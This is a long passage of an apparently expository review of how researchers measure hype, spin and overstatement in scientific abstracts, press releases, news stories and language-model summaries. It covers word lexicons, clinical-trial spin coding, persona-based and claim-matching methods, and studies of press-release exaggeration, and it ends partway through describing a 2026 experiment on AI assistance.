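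Nearly all the growth per word was in biology, which rose from 115 to 154 listed terms per 10,000 words, and electrical engineering, which rose from 118 to 155. Applied linguistics and sociology stayed close to 150. The list was very broad, and "important", "very" and "new" were among the most frequent terms in every field, so not every counted term was promotional.

Scientists can also strengthen a claim without praising anything, by leaving out hedges such as "may" or "perhaps". Yao, Wei and Wang (2023), in *Promoting research by reducing uncertainty in academic writing*, found that hedges became less common in the full text of papers in the journal *Science* between 1997 and 2021, and suggest that this is a subtle way of promoting research. Poole and colleagues (2019), in *Epistemic stance and the construction of knowledge*, found that biochemistry papers from 1972 to 2017 came to use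 fewer hedges and more boosters, words such as "clearly" and "prove" that express certainty. Millar and Batalo found that hedges and boosters in the abstracts of NIH-funded papers followed broadly the same trends as in grant applications, where the writing had become more confident.

Other results fit less well with a rise in promotional writing. Yang and Guo (2025), in *"We find that…"*, examined 240 papers in education, history, mechanical engineering and physics. Between 1960 and 2020, hedges and boosters together fell by 32.5%. Hedges fell more than boosters, but boosters should have risen if authors had simply become bolder. Yang and Guo think authors increasingly prefer an objective style based on data. A sentence such as "blood pressure fell in 12 of 40 patients" needs neither a hedge nor a booster.

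The choice of which words to count may even reverse the trend a study finds. According to Yang and Guo's review, Hyland and Jiang found that boosters declined in applied linguistics, sociology and, slightly, biology between 1965 and 2015. But Hyland and Jiang's later study of hype, which covered the same fields and years with a longer list of words, found that boosters became more common in all three.

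### AI-written abstracts

In a much broader study, *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*, Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth (2025) counted words from the 139-word lexicon, relative to length, in the abstracts of nearly 17 million journal articles published across the academic disciplines between 2000 and 2024. Promotional words became more common in all 23 fields studied, and the increase sped up in 2023. Business had the highest rate for most of the period, but computer science has now overtaken it. Mathematicians use fewer such words than most, though their rate has also risen noticeably since AI writing tools arrived. The results were very similar when the team repeated the analysis with a list that combined those of Vinkers and colleagues and of Hyland and Jiang.

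ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so the team also looked for signs of AI-written text. They picked the 300 words that were most over-represented in a set of AI-written abstracts compared with human-written ones, such as "delve", "intricacies" and "showcases". In computer science and engineering, these words were more than three times as common in 2024 as in 2020. In history, philosophy and sociology, they became 50 to 60% more common, but the word list came from scientific and technical abstracts and may work less well in those fields.

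In computer science, mathematics, medicine and physics, Cunningham and colleagues then compared the quarter of papers that used the most AI words to the quarter that used the fewest. Promotional words were about 30% more frequent in the papers with the most AI words. The gap was modest relative to the ordinary variation between papers, ranging from 0.31 standard deviations in mathematics to 0.51 in medicine.

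Some of this gap comes from the method, because "groundbreaking" is on both lists and a paper that uses it scores higher on both. People with an ornate style may also have used both kinds of words long before chatbots existed. The timing is better evidence that AI tools contributed. The frequency of the AI words had been fairly stable for two decades, then rose sharply from 2023, just when promotional words began to rise faster. Cunningham and colleagues expect their measure to stop working as the vocabulary of AI systems moves closer to that of people, and they say newer tools may write less promotional prose.

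They describe the trend as a "loss of objectivity" and a move towards "hyperbolic claims about research significance". The evidence supports a weaker claim, because it covers only the wording.

### The same words in context

The lexicon includes "first", "key" and "quality", which often aren't used as praise. It also includes "essential", but an essential fatty acid is one that people have to get from food. Such words are on the list because Millar and colleagues let a word qualify even if nearly 70% of its uses were neutral. The problem gets worse when researchers apply the list to other kinds of text. In grant applications "significant" mostly meant "important", but in papers, as Millar and colleagues acknowledge, it mostly refers to statistical significance.

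In the orthopaedic abstracts, "significant" and "systematic" were among the words with the largest absolute increases, and a systematic review is just a type of study. When Halvorson and colleagues removed these two words and "rigorous", the number of promotional words per abstract still more than doubled, from 0.9 to 2.0. One of their other results looks like a counting error. They report that "dire" fell by 152 uses per million words, which means that surgeons in 1985 would have written "dire" more often than they wrote "novel" in 2020. A likelier explanation is that the program also found "dire" inside "direct". ("Top", one of the biggest risers, also occurs inside "postoperative".)

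Batalo and colleagues had annotators judge the words in context, reading 50 sentences from recent NIH applications for each of the lexicon's 11 novelty words. The annotators first asked whether the word expressed a positive judgement, which "first" does not in "the first weeks of therapy". If it did, they marked it as hype when any of several conditions held. The word might be extreme in itself, like "unparalleled", or add nothing, as in "discovered a novel gene". The applicant might have amplified it ("truly novel") or paired it with another promotional word ("innovative and creative"). In doubtful cases the annotators considered the tone of the whole sentence. A word did not count as adding nothing if the applicant gave a reason for it, as in "innovative because no previous research has identified" something.

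After discussion, the annotators labeled "innovative" as hype in 82% of its uses, "novel" in 36% and "first" in 34%. "Novel" had the largest absolute increase of any word in the grant applications, but nearly two-thirds of its uses were not promotional by these rules. Across the whole sample, 72% of the uses were hype, but that figure counts a rare word like "unparalleled" as heavily as "novel", so the share in ordinary text is probably lower.

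The team also tested whether a computer could make these judgements, using a fifth of the sentences, about 108. A program that always answered "hype" would have been right 73.1% of the time. A fourth person, who had not seen the guidelines, agreed with the annotators' labels on 82.4% of the sentences. BERT, a small language model that the team trained on the other sentences, reached 86.1%. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, reached 83.3% when given only a short definition. The smallest Llama 3.1 model scored between 64% and 66%, worse than always answering "hype".

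BERT led the fourth person by only four sentences, which is not good evidence that the model is better than people at identifying hype. Much stronger models now exist and might well do better. But a perfect score would only mean that a model had reproduced the annotators' labels, including their rule that "revolutionary" is practically always hype. Batalo and colleagues point out that people can tell whether a method was revolutionary only after seeing its effect on the field, information the sentence doesn't contain.

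The counts show that the wording of biomedical abstracts and grant applications has changed since the 1980s. Several teams found this using different word lists, and the increase usually remains after correcting for length, although it is far smaller than the most striking percentages suggest. The counts cannot show whether scientists are overstating their results, because they contain no information about those results. Scientists may be using stronger words for the same claims. By 2020, "novel" appeared in 36% of the NIH abstracts and "critical" in 25%, and Millar and colleagues suggest that overuse is weakening such words until they mean little more than "new" and "important". Some of the praise may also be deserved. A dataset that scientists call "massive" may be massive by 1985 standards, and Vinkers and colleagues could not rule out that science had improved enough to justify the more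 positive words.

A text with few words from the lexicon can still overstate its results. Stanford's press release about the 2016 stroke trial had the headline "Stem cells shown safe, beneficial for chronic stroke patients". The headline claimed a benefit that a trial with no comparison group could not show, yet it contains no words from the lexicon. "Effective" is in the lexicon, and it would count as promotional even in a report of a large randomised trial that had proved the treatment worked. To detect overstatement, researchers have to check the wording against the results, or compare texts that describe the same results in different words.

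## Can bold wording be told apart from strong results?

Stanford's press release and the Reuters Health report on the 2016 stroke trial described the same 18 patients, so the difference between "effective" and "associated with" comes from the wording, not the results. Readers usually have only one description of a study, so they can't make this comparison.

To separate wording from results, researchers have to assess the results without relying on the authors' own description. Medical researchers have done this by selecting trials whose main result was disappointing. More recently, computer scientists have used language models to rewrite an abstract many times from the same results, or to match each claim in a paper to the evidence for it.

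### Spin in clinical trials

In clinical trials, spin is reporting that makes a treatment look better than the result on the primary outcome supports. Boutron, Dutton and colleagues looked for it only in randomised trials with no statistically significant difference on the primary outcome (*Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results*, 2010). By convention, a difference is significant if one at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time when the treatment has no effect. A trial that misses this threshold has not shown that the treatment works, so claiming that it works goes beyond the evidence.

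The team examined 616 reports of trials published in December 2006, and 72 qualified. Two readers went through each one with a standard form and recorded spin separately for each part of the text.

| Part of the report | Reports with spin |
|---|---|
| Title | 18% |
| Abstract: results | 38% |
| Abstract: conclusions | 58% |
| Main text: results | 29% |
| Main text: discussion | 43% |
| Main text: conclusions | 50% |

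Spin was most common in the conclusions of the abstract, which is unfortunate because many doctors read only the abstract. It appeared there in 58% of the reports, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way because the sample was small. In 24% of the reports, those conclusions dealt only with how effective the treatment was. Boutron and colleagues counted reporting strategies as spin "whatever their motive", so they didn't have to guess whether anyone meant to mislead.

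*'Spin' in published biomedical literature* (Chiu, Grundy and Bero, 2017) describes several forms of spin, collected from 35 studies. Authors may emphasise a secondary outcome that improved and leave out the primary one. They may recommend the treatment to doctors anyway. They may also claim that two treatments work equally well because the trial found no significant difference between them. This inference is wrong because a small trial can easily miss a real difference. Showing that treatments are about equally good requires a trial designed for that purpose.

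Coders also grade how serious the spin is. On Boutron and colleagues' scale, a conclusion has high spin if it expresses no uncertainty, doesn't call for further trials and doesn't mention that the primary result was non-significant. It also has high spin if it recommends using the treatment. Chiu and colleagues combined the studies that used this scale and found high spin in the conclusions of 30% of abstracts and 22% of main texts.

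*Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* (Singstock, Abdul Khader and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of spin in research on multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. In one trial, the rate of cancer progression or death was about 15% lower with the treatment being tested. But a difference at least this large would appear in nearly half of such trials even if the treatment had no effect. The trial's investigators blamed the result partly on "baseline imbalances" between the groups, and still described the treatment as an important option.

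Singstock and colleagues checked 71 myeloma trials for spin, including successful ones. They found it in 14 of the 22 trials with a non-significant primary outcome (64%) and in 9 of the 46 with a significant one (20%). They also judged that the conclusions of 63 trials agreed with the primary result, and these must include at least 17 of the 25 trials with spin. Most of the spin was therefore in tone and emphasis, such as calling a result "encouraging".

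Singstock and colleagues found spin in 26% of the trials with industry or mixed funding and in 67% of those with only non-profit funding. The most likely reason is that the non-profit trials failed more often, which left more disappointing results to spin. When the team adjusted for this and other factors, funding made no significant difference. Chiu and colleagues had also found the evidence on funding inconclusive.

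Other reviews of trials with non-significant primary outcomes found broadly similar rates of spin. Across the studies that Chiu and colleagues collected, the median share of abstracts with spin was 60%. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* found spin in 57% of abstracts and 67% of main texts for 93 heart trials in leading journals. Hamdan, Niewchas and colleagues (2025), in *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts*, found it in 35 of 66 abstracts on allergy and immunology. *Spin in Randomized Controlled Trials in Obstetrics and Gynecology* found lower rates, 33% of abstracts and 40% of main texts.

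Such figures are comparable only if the coders used the same definition. *Ninety‐Seven Percent of Trials Investigating Robotic Interventions in Physiotherapy Contained Abstract Spin* counts an abstract as spun if it doesn't mention adverse events, and 90% of the abstracts didn't. That is a real omission, but Boutron and colleagues did not count it as spin. The broader definition doesn't fully explain the 97% figure, though. Among the abstracts where the question applied, 92% presented a non-significant primary result as evidence that the treatment worked.

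The method is weaker when there is no primary outcome to check against. In studies without randomisation, coders look instead for claims of cause and effect, and one team cited by Chiu and colleagues found them in 53% of 128 abstracts. Stanford's "effective in restoring motor function" would count as such a claim. Coders are still comparing the wording with what the study's design can show.

Some research on hype in medical AI counts strong wording without showing whether the results justify it. In *Unravelling the Spin and Selective Reporting in Medical AI Research*, Yuan and Tan coded 423 studies published in 2023. They report that 71% contained strong statements such as "clearly shows" and that 48% of the abstracts contained qualifiers that subtly strengthened the findings, giving "might" as an example. But "clearly shows" is accurate if a program clearly outperforms doctors, and "might"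 is normally a hedge. *Overinterpretation of findings in machine learning prediction model studies in oncology* similarly reports an overly strong or leading word in 56% of 62 papers. Yuan and Tan's finding that researchers in 24% of the studies recommended clinical use without having tested the system on outside data in the same study is more informative, because anyone can check for this however carefully a paper is worded.

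Coding spin also requires judgement. Of the 34 studies in Chiu and colleagues' review that assessed published papers, 27 used more than one independent coder, but only two hid the authors, funder or journal from the coders. A coder who expects drug companies to exaggerate may be more likely to see spin in a paper if they know a drug company funded it.

### Thirty abstracts for the same paper

Qiu, Chen and Li (2025), in *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*, used language models to create the kind of comparison that the two stroke reports happened to provide. They wanted to measure rhetorical strength, or how boldly a text presents a given body of results, in 8,485 papers submitted between 2017 and 2025 to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

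Qiu had first asked a model to rate how much each abstract overstated the findings. According to *Measuring AI Hype*, an account of a talk she gave, published by the University of Michigan institute MIDAS, the ratings were mostly two or three out of ten regardless of the paper. She then asked for a series of abstracts ranging from very cautious to very promotional. The model could write the extremes, but its intermediate versions were indistinguishable from them. It did much better when she asked it to play a character.

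The team therefore wrote descriptions of 30 personas. One was a mid-career academic who had suffered harsh reviews and stressed every limitation, another was a sleep-deprived PhD student, and many were well-known researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton. For each paper, GPT-4o-mini extracted the methods, experiments and results and left out the authors' narrative. A model then wrote 30 abstracts from these, one per persona, each within 15 words of the original's length. Finally, GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, compared the original abstract with each of the 30 and chose the one in each pair that made the stronger claim. The boldest persona was "Fei-Fei Li", whose instructions asked for an optimistic tone, so the results are not evidence of how the real researchers write.

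To turn wins and losses into a score, the team used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that works much like chess ratings. It assigns every abstract a strength, which is a positive number. If abstract A has strength *a* and abstract B has strength *b*, then

P(A beats B) = *a*/(*a* + *b*)

An abstract of strength 2 beats personas of strength 1, 2 and 4 with probability 2/3, 1/2 and 1/3, respectively. In practice, the researchers knew the wins and had to work back to the strengths. They first compared the personas with one another 8,700 times to set the strength of each. Then they found the strength that best explained each real abstract's 30 results. An abstract that won all 30 would get an infinite strength, so they also assumed that extreme values are unlikely.

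The final score is the natural logarithm of the strength. An abstract that scores one unit higher than another should win about 73% of comparisons between them, and one that scores two units higher should win 88%. The real abstracts scored between −4.7 and 4.5.

The team's checks mostly supported the scores. They randomly split the personas into two groups of 15 and scored every paper with each group, and the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.89. They also asked 42 people with computer science degrees to judge 69 of the pairs, with about six people per pair. The majority agreed with GPT-4o on 88.4% of these pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. However, only 24 of the 69 pairs included a human-written abstract.

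Neither GPT-4o nor the human judges saw the papers' results. They had to pick the "more overclaiming" of two abstracts, but without the results they could only tell which was bolder. The score therefore ranks abstracts by boldness, and a score of zero marks the average of the 30 personas, not the point where overstatement begins. If a paper proved a famous conjecture, the boldest of the 31 abstracts might be the only accurate one.

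The comparison is also limited by the quality of the extraction. The persona writers did not get the paper's discussion of earlier work, so an abstract that makes a strong claim because earlier methods had all failed would look bolder than it should.

Average scores fell slightly from 2018 to 2022 and rose sharply after 2023. Papers in applied areas such as computer vision were bolder than theoretical ones. The scores had almost no correlation with the ratings that ICLR's peer reviewers gave the papers (−0.015). If reviewers can recognise good work, this suggests that the method separated style from quality, because otherwise better papers would have scored higher. The weak correlation also suggests that a bold abstract does little to sway people who read the whole paper.

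Bolder papers were later cited more. Each extra unit of boldness score was associated with about 24 more citations, after the team adjusted for reviewer ratings, subfield and year. Each extra point from the reviewers was associated with about 89 more. The wording may not have caused the extra citations, because the team did not adjust for who the authors were, and people at famous laboratories may both write more boldly and get cited more.

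### Did AI writing tools cause the rise?

Qiu and colleagues write in their abstract that the use of AI writing tools "largely" drove the increase in boldness after 2023. Their findings better support the weaker claim in their results section, that the increase is "more consistent with" the spread of such tools than with a separate change in authors' behaviour.

Their main evidence comes from a statistical method that estimates what share of a large collection of text is AI-written. The method doesn't work on single abstracts, so the team sorted 2,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 into ten equal groups by score. Estimated AI use was 9.0% in the mildest group and 20.9% in the boldest. Across the ten groups, the correlation between average score and estimated AI use was 0.904.

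A correlation that high is less impressive between groups of papers than between individual papers, because averaging across 200 papers removes most of the differences among them. AI use also falls slightly in four of the nine steps from one group to the next, although the team says it increases at every step.

The method might have mistaken bold human writing for AI writing, but the team tested this well. In papers from 2017 to 2023, estimated AI use was below 1% in every group, including the boldest. Nearly all of these papers were from before AI writing tools were common. Among the persona abstracts, which were all written by a model, the bolder ones did not get higher estimates either.

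Authors who use AI may also differ from those who don't, which is harder to rule out. Researchers in applied fields already wrote more boldly, and they may have adopted AI tools sooner. Meanwhile, ICLR submissions rose from over 10,000 for 2025 to nearly 20,000 for 2026, and the added competition gives authors a reason to write more boldly with or without AI.

The published figures also allow a rough check of whether AI-written text could explain the whole increase in scores. The average score was about 0.4 higher in 2024–2025 than in 2017–2023, while estimated AI use rose from about 0.5% to 15%. AI-written text would therefore have to score about 2.8 units higher than human text. The persona abstracts scored only about one unit higher, on average, than the human abstracts from 2017–2023, which would explain roughly a third of the increase.

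That may be too low, because the method misses a lot of AI text. Its average estimate for the persona abstracts, which were entirely AI-written, was only 57%. If it misses as much in real papers, AI use in 2024–2025 was closer to 27%, and the same one-unit gap would explain about 60% of the increase. Both figures are rough, because the team chose the personas to cover a wide range of styles, not to imitate what authors actually ask a chatbot to do.

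Engineers' abstracts show a similar pattern. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) covers abstracts from 2000 to 2025 and describes a recent shift towards more assertive prose, largely or entirely in the abstracts that look AI-influenced. But the researchers identified AI influence by writing style, as Cunningham and colleagues did in their study of 17 million papers, so some of the overlap between assertive prose and AI influence results from the method.

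AI tools probably account for a good part of the increase, but this evidence isn't enough to show that the increase is largely due to them. Researchers could settle the question by giving an AI tool to some authors at random and comparing their abstracts with everyone else's.

### Matching claims to the evidence in the same paper

Telling whether a claim is overstated or just bold requires checking the evidence for it. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used language models to do this for 10,641 claims from 872 papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference. It included only papers whose reviewers all gave the same overall score, since those reviews were likely to be more reliable.

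Eight models first picked out the sentences in the abstract and introduction that made claims about the authors' own work. They then searched the rest of the paper for sentences, tables and figures that supported each claim. The models decided both steps by majority vote. Next, each model scored how far the wording went beyond the evidence, from 0 for a well-stated claim to 1 for a clearly overstated one. They did this once with only the paper's evidence and again with each of the peer reviews. Reading a review raised the scores slightly, by 0.028 on average.

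James and colleagues illustrate the scale with a paper about how language models represent sentences. These models turn text into embeddings, lists of numbers that can be pictured as points in space. The paper's measurements and plots showed these points moving towards the origin, or zero point, during training. The team wrote several versions of the claim, kept the evidence the same, and used a model they had trained on the earlier scores to rate each version.

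| What the claim asserts | Score |
|---|---|
| The observations "suggest" that movement towards the origin is one of several processes at work | 0.1 |
| The points move towards the origin, and more areas are "now better defined" | 0.2 |
| The inward movement is "consistent" and "clarifies under-represented regions" | 0.6 |
| "We formally prove" that the points converge at the origin | 0.85 |

The order is sensible, but the exact numbers are harder to interpret. The paper contains no formal proof, so the last claim is false and clearly fits the scoring instructions' description of a 1.0, which is major exaggeration or strong misrepresentation. The claims differ in content as well as tone, since "one of several" conveys information that the others don't.

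To check the scores, James and colleagues asked two people with PhD-level training to rate 30 claims each. The raters' agreement with the models, corrected for chance, was 0.62, which the team calls substantial. This is reasonable for such a subjective task, but it is based on very few ratings from two people.

Models may also make the same mistakes, in which case a majority of eight is not much more reliable than one. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, 2025) tested 22 language models on medical abstracts and found them all more susceptible to spin than human experts. The models could generally recognise spin when asked, and better instructions reduced its effect on them. That is encouraging for RIGOURATE, whose instructions are explicitly about exaggeration. Stronger models have come out since both studies, but they too would need to be checked against more than two people.

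Another weakness in the search for evidence is that the models are told to look for passages that *support* the claim. If the authors report in a later section that their method failed on half the tests, that passage may never reach the scoring models. Such omissions are a common way to mislead readers, as the news stories about platelet-rich plasma showed. The models also don't judge whether the paper's experiments were sound, so a claim can score 0 even when the authors compared their system only with weak rivals.

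James and colleagues trained smaller models to predict the scores. The best reached an agreement of 0.58 with the averaged scores, up from 0.32 before training. It did better when given the figures and tables as well as the text. Scoring new papers this way takes little computing power, but the 0.58 only measures how well one model reproduces the scores of eight others. The team recommends treating a high score as a reason for a person to look more closely at a paper, not as grounds for rejecting it.

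### How the methods compare

| Method | What it holds fixed | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spin coding (Boutron and colleagues) | A non-significant result on an outcome chosen in advance | Exaggeration in successful trials, and most fields outside medicine | Two trained readers per report, after screening hundreds of reports |
| Persona comparison (Qiu and colleagues) | The methods and results from which the models write | The point at which boldness becomes overstatement | 30 AI-written abstracts and 30 comparisons per paper |
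| Claim matching (James and colleagues) | The evidence found in the same paper | Flawed experiments, and contrary evidence that the search leaves out | Eight models for the original labels, then one small model per new paper |

Spin coding is the most reliable way to judge a single paper, because the standard it applies was set before anyone wrote the conclusion. But it works for few papers, and only 72 of the 616 reports that Boutron and colleagues examined qualified. The persona method can handle thousands of papers and is better suited to measuring trends, since an error that affects every year equally won't create a false rise. Claim matching comes closest to measuring overstatement in any kind of paper, but so far it has the least evidence that its scores are right.

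None of these methods can identify underclaiming. Suppose a team has a machine-checked proof and writes that its results "may suggest" the theorem is true. Spin coding wouldn't apply. The persona method would give the abstract a low score, as it would a suitably modest abstract about a weak result. RIGOURATE would score the claim at or near 0, which is also how it scores a well-stated claim. The same problem arises when researchers conclude from a non-significant result that a treatment is useless, although their trial was too small to tell. RIGOURATE would be the easiest to adapt, because the evidence it matches to a claim could also show that the claim is too weak, and its scale would only need to extend below zero.

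## How do claims change between the paper and the news?

Most people learn about research from the news, and by then a press officer and a journalist have usually reworded its claims. To find out where a claim gets stronger, researchers grade its strength on the same scale in the paper, the press release and the news story.

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) graded the claims in 462 press releases on health research, the papers behind them and 668 resulting news stories. Twenty leading British universities had issued the press releases in 2011.

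The coders looked at causal wording, advice, and conclusions about people drawn from research on animals or cells. They graded causal wording on a seven-step scale, with "Drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" near the bottom, "might increase" and "can increase" higher, and "increases" at the top. They applied this scale only to studies that had observed people without intervening, because such studies can rarely show what causes what. The scale for advice ran from none, through hints and recommendations to doctors, to telling readers what to do. For animal research, the coders checked whether the text referred to people, for example by mentioning "a pregnant woman's stress". Coding each set of texts took three to four hours. A second coder graded about a quarter of the sets and agreed 91% of the time.

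Sumner and colleagues called a release or story exaggerated if it went further than the paper. They compared its wording with the paper's and didn't check either against the evidence. They therefore missed overstatements that a release repeated from the paper, and counted a release as exaggerated even when the evidence supported its stronger claim. The team assumed that papers overstate their findings more often than they understate them, so they think their figures are probably too low.

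### Exaggerated releases and exaggerated news

Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the study with 348 releases that the same universities issued in 2014 and 2015. This time two people coded every text.

| | Releases that went beyond the paper, 2011 | Same, 2014–15 | News that did so if the release did / did not, 2011 | Same, 2014–15 |
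|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 51% | 58% / 17% | 49% / 60% |
| Causal claims | 33% | 27% | 81% / 18% | 82% / 16% |
| From animals to people | 36% | 21% | 86% / 10% | 72% / 9% |

In the 2011 sample, 81% of news stories made an exaggerated causal claim when the press release contained one, compared with 18% when it didn't, so exaggeration was about four and a half times as common. The odds ratio was higher, at roughly 20. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, which gives about 4.3 for 81% and 0.22 for 18%. The odds ratios were 6.5 for exaggerated advice and 56 for exaggerated conclusions about people.

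Journalists also exaggerated when the press release did not, but less often. The published figures imply that about 71% to 86% of exaggerated stories, depending on the type of claim, followed an exaggerated release. This doesn't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration, since press officers and journalists may be prone to exaggerate the same papers. Sumner and colleagues also warn against simply shifting the blame from journalists to press officers, because scientists approve most releases.

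The link held up for causal claims and animal research in the later sample but disappeared for advice. Bratton and colleagues suspect this is because of how they defined exaggerated advice. If a study linked chocolate to a lower risk of disease, for example, a responsible press officer might add that people still shouldn't eat too much of it, and the coders had to count this as exaggerated advice. Exaggeration of animal research may have dropped because many of the universities had since promised to mention animals openly in their press releases.

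Causal overstatements in press releases seem to have become rarer after the 2014 study appeared. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports a fall from 28% of releases on observational studies in 2014 to 13% in 2015. However, the margins of error overlap, and the researchers acknowledge that the drop could be a natural fluctuation.

Exaggeration in a press release may modestly increase news coverage, but neither British study found a significant difference. In 2011, newspapers picked up 57% of the releases with exaggerated causal claims and 50% of the others. Exaggerated releases were picked up more often in all six comparisons across the two studies, by 1 to 12 percentage points, and the samples were too small to rule out a real advantage. Bratton and colleagues cite a Dutch study of 129 releases in which exaggerated ones were 1.5 times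 as likely to make the news.

### A randomised trial of press releases

Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, tested whether better press releases lead to better news by changing releases before they went out. Nine British press offices sent in drafts, and the team randomly assigned 312 of them to four groups. For one group, the researchers suggested wording that matched the study design, such as "may increase" for an observational study and "increases" for an experiment. For another, they suggested a sentence explaining whether the study could show cause and effect. A third group received both suggestions, and the control group received a trivial edit, such as replacing "beverage" with "drink". The press offices could refuse any of these edits. Coders who did not know which group each release was in then graded 2,257 news stories.

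The main analysis compared the groups as randomised, whether or not the press offices had accepted the changes. Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of stories when the researchers had tried to align the wording and in 52% when they had not, a small but significant difference. The main claims in the text matched the evidence in 62% and 60% of stories, and coverage was 55% in both cases. Statements about cause and effect appeared in 15% of stories when the researchers had suggested one and in 10% when they had not, but this difference was not significant.

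Even the result for headlines is uncertain. It came from the group that received both suggestions, where 62% of headlines matched the evidence, compared with 52% in the control group. With new wording alone, the figure was 49%.

The trial had little chance of finding a large effect, because the releases ended up much alike. Many drafts were already cautious, and the press offices accepted only 41% of the suggested headline changes. Adams and colleagues therefore also compared releases by their final content, ignoring the random assignment, and found much larger differences. News headlines matched the evidence in 60% of stories when the release headline did and in 32% when it did not. Releases that included a statement about cause and effect also got more coverage (66% against 52%).

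These secondary results are correlational, as the team acknowledges, so they are no better as evidence of cause than the earlier studies. Press offices that write careful releases may also pick different topics or deal with different journalists. The most convincing result is that the explicit statements appeared in 20% of stories when the release had one and in under 1% when it did not. Journalists who included such a statement therefore probably took it from the release, although most stories left it out even when the release had one.

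### Genetics, quantum science and AI in the news

In an earlier study, published in 2004, Tania Bubela and Timothy Caulfield reached a more favorable conclusion about journalists after comparing newspaper reports on genetics with the papers they covered. According to *Pharmacogenetics and the print media*, they used 626 articles published in 26 newspapers between 1995 and 2001. Wang and Xu report that 26% of the articles had slight hype and 11% had moderate to high hype, which leaves 63% with none.

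The numbers are close to those of Sumner and colleagues, although the two findings sound like opposites. About 37% of Bubela and Caulfield's genetics articles contained at least slight hype, and 36% to 47% of Sumner's British health stories went beyond the paper, depending on the type of claim. The studies used different scales, so the match may be partly luck. Bubela and Caulfield also found that 15% of the newspaper articles mentioned risks, compared with about 5% of the scientific papers, so a journalist could report a paper faithfully and still give readers a one-sided picture.

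Comparing each story with its paper also cannot reveal bias in which papers journalists cover. *Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies reported by newspapers* examined studies of links between diseases and possible risk factors. Newspapers covered 13.1% of the studies that first reported a link but only 2.4% of those that later re-examined one. So even when every story is accurate, readers will often miss the later result.

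Some recent studies judge news stories without comparing them to the papers they cover. Wang and Xu coded 192 online stories about quantum science published by national US outlets in 2022 and 2023. They classed 16% as exaggerated, based on words such as "breakthrough" and the tone around them. Like the word counts in abstracts, this method measures bold wording more than overstatement. Far more stories mentioned benefits (77%) than risks (24%), and 69% mentioned no uncertainty. Writers with a background in science or technology gave more substantive detail, but they were not significantly less likely to exaggerate. Wang and Xu consider their 16% in line with the genetics study, for which they cite a range of 11% to 26%, but those figures are for two separate categories and add up to 37%.

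*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) studied 208 articles about AI published in the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022, shortly before ChatGPT was released. Most used neither extravagant promises nor the language of disappointment, but disappointment was more common. More than half mentioned limits to what AI could do. The few grand promises usually took up only a sentence or two and were connected to people from the industry.

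The tone depended heavily on whom the journalist quoted. Of the articles in which everyone quoted had a stake in the AI product, 71% mainly stressed benefits, compared with 12% of those in which nobody did. Some of this gap must come from the topic, because a reporter writing about a new product will call its maker, and one writing about surveillance will call a campaigner.

Vicsek and colleagues conclude that AI was not in a hype phase that year. Their conclusion describes the tone of the coverage, not its accuracy. Some writers told readers to lower their expectations, and language models improved rapidly soon afterwards.

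In *Ask Me Anything*, Bareis (2026) studies how chatbots were presented, starting with ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Bareis interprets the websites of six chatbots, statements by 17 prominent figures, mostly from the technology industry, and 86 *New York Times* articles. OpenAI invited users to "Ask me anything", which in Bareis's view presented a text-prediction program as a source of knowledge. The newspaper often described a battle between technology giants, and did so more than the companies' own leaders. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the newspaper that the word "race" sometimes concerned him.

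Bareis explains well how these stories spread but does not test the claims against evidence. This is a serious gap, because the article defines hype as exaggerated and implausible. For instance, it quotes Bill Gates's statement that AI is as revolutionary as mobile phones and the internet without examining whether he might be right. It also treats warnings that AI could cause human extinction as part of the hype without showing that they exaggerate the risk.

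### Summaries written by language models

Readers can now get a summary of a paper from a chatbot instead of a journalist. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They looked for three ways a summary can broaden a conclusion. It can turn a result about a certain number of patients into one about patients in general. It can change "the drug reduced pain" to "the drug reduces pain". Or it can turn a finding into a recommendation, like the advice that press officers add.

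Overall, the odds of a broad conclusion were about twice as high in the models' summaries as in the original abstracts, but the models differed greatly. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries. Asking ChatGPT-4o to avoid inaccuracies raised the number to 80. The three Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. Reducing the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0.7 to 0 lowered the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

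For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with expert summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad conclusion. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect.

Peters and Chin-Yee did not check whether the evidence justified the broader conclusions, as it sometimes does. They found that newer models tended to do worse, but they compared a few models from different companies, and the comparison ended in March 2025. Much more capable models have come out since, so these rates may not apply to the ones people use today.

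### Ten minutes of AI

In October 2026 the University of California, Berkeley, issued a press release with the headline "Using AI for just 10 minutes erodes your ability to persist at hard things". It called the research a "landmark study", as Cutts (2026) reports in *Are scientists to blame for sensationalist science news?*

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people online. In the first, everyone had 15 fraction problems to solve, and one group could ask GPT-5 for the answers to the first 12. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and compared the groups on the last three problems. Participants could skip any problem, without a penalty for skipping or answering wrongly. The researchers used skipping to measure persistence.

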